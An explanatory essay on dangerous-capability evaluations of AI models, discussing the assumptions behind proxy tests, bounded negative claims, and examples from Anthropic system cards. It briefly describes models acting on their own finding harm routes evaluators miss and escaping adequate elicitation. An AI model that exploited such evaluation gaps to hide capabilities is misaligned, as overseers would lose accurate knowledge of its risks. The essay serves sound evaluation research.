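Evaluators usually can't test a dangerous task directly. They list the ways in which a model might cause harm, design safer proxy tasks, and try to get the model to do those. If it fails, the developer may argue that the model is safe to release. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out three assumptions behind this argument:

1. The evaluators have considered every relevant way of causing harm.
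2. Success at the proxy task is necessary for success at the dangerous one.
3. The evaluators have elicited the model's capabilities adequately.

The second assumption is that a model can't do the dangerous task unless it can do the proxy. If that is true, a model that can't do the proxy can't do the dangerous task either. The argument fails if there is another way to do the dangerous task. Suppose evaluators test whether a model can break into a company's network by asking it to find an unknown flaw in the company's software. A model that can't find one might still get in by persuading an employee to reveal a password.

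To warn that a model is dangerous, evaluators must make the reverse assumption, that success at the proxy is sufficient for success at the dangerous task. An easy proxy can therefore help rule out a danger even if it can't establish one. A model that can't write a simple program is very unlikely to write sophisticated malicious software, but the ability to write a simple program is little reason for concern.

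How defensible the assumptions are depends on who might cause the harm:

| Assumption | People misuse the model | The model acts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Every route considered | Evaluators must find every route that attackers could find | The model may notice routes that people haven't |
| Proxy is necessary | Evaluators must understand the threat as well as attackers do | The model may succeed in unfamiliar ways that don't need the proxy skill |
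| Adequate elicitation | Evaluators must get at least as much out of the model as attackers could | Evaluators must get close to the model's true limit |

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify the assumptions about misuse, but see no clear way to justify the last two for a model acting on its own. Even for misuse, the standard is demanding. Evaluators can probably do better than amateurs but perhaps not than a state's specialists, and they lose much of their advantage if someone steals the model's parameters.

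Claims about future models need further assumptions. Developers hope that a less dangerous skill will appear before the dangerous one, early enough for a test to detect it. But one improvement could produce both skills at once, or the second could follow before the next test. Even a skill that evaluators are watching can appear soon after a model fails a test for it. Claude Mythos Preview failed AISI's Cooling Tower simulation, and a newer checkpoint succeeded only a month later.

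Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. Publication is easy to defend because it lets outside experts object to a particular step in the reasoning. The halt is more contentious because, for high-risk systems, the rule would require one almost regardless of the test results. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that nobody can yet justify several of the assumptions.

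### Claims with stated limits

A developer can reply that many decisions don't require a claim about every possible context. Evaluators can support a narrower claim that names the version of the model, the elicitation, the resources and the period. For example, a developer might report that between March and May, six specialists with 200 hours of work and permission to retrain the model didn't get it to complete any of 40 tasks. (The example is invented.)

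That statement records what happened. The further claim that less skilled attackers would also fail is an inference, but readers can assess it because the limits are stated. For example, a critic could object that attackers might have more than 200 hours, or that someone released a better harness in June. Barnett and Thiergart accept this kind of inference for misuse in principle, because the danger from misuse depends on what attackers can get out of a model rather than on its full potential.

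Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 contains a well-worded example. Expert teams used the model in an exercise on biological threats, and graders scored their reports. In the passage that Zvi quotes, Anthropic writes that "no report to date has scored higher than 3 out of 10 on feasibility". The claim covers only one measure and the reports submitted so far, and it doesn't imply that no team could do better. Anthropic also discloses that the teams had significant operational problems, some of which may have come from the software around the model, so better software might have raised the scores. Zvi isn't convinced that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

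The same passage includes a weaker negative claim, about people without the model. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, and in another, 14 of 16 said so. The time limit is clear, but the only evidence is the participants' opinion of what they could have done. The programmers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

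A negative claim can also be relative to another model. In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concludes that the model doesn't advance the frontier of capability beyond the company's most capable model. This is easier to test than an absolute denial, because evaluators can give both models the same tasks, but it offers little reassurance if they have underestimated the stronger model. A negative claim also has to state accurately what resources the model had. Six days after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected a stated limit of one million tokens to "an unlimited token budget". A failure with an unlimited budget would be much stronger evidence of inability than a failure with one million tokens.
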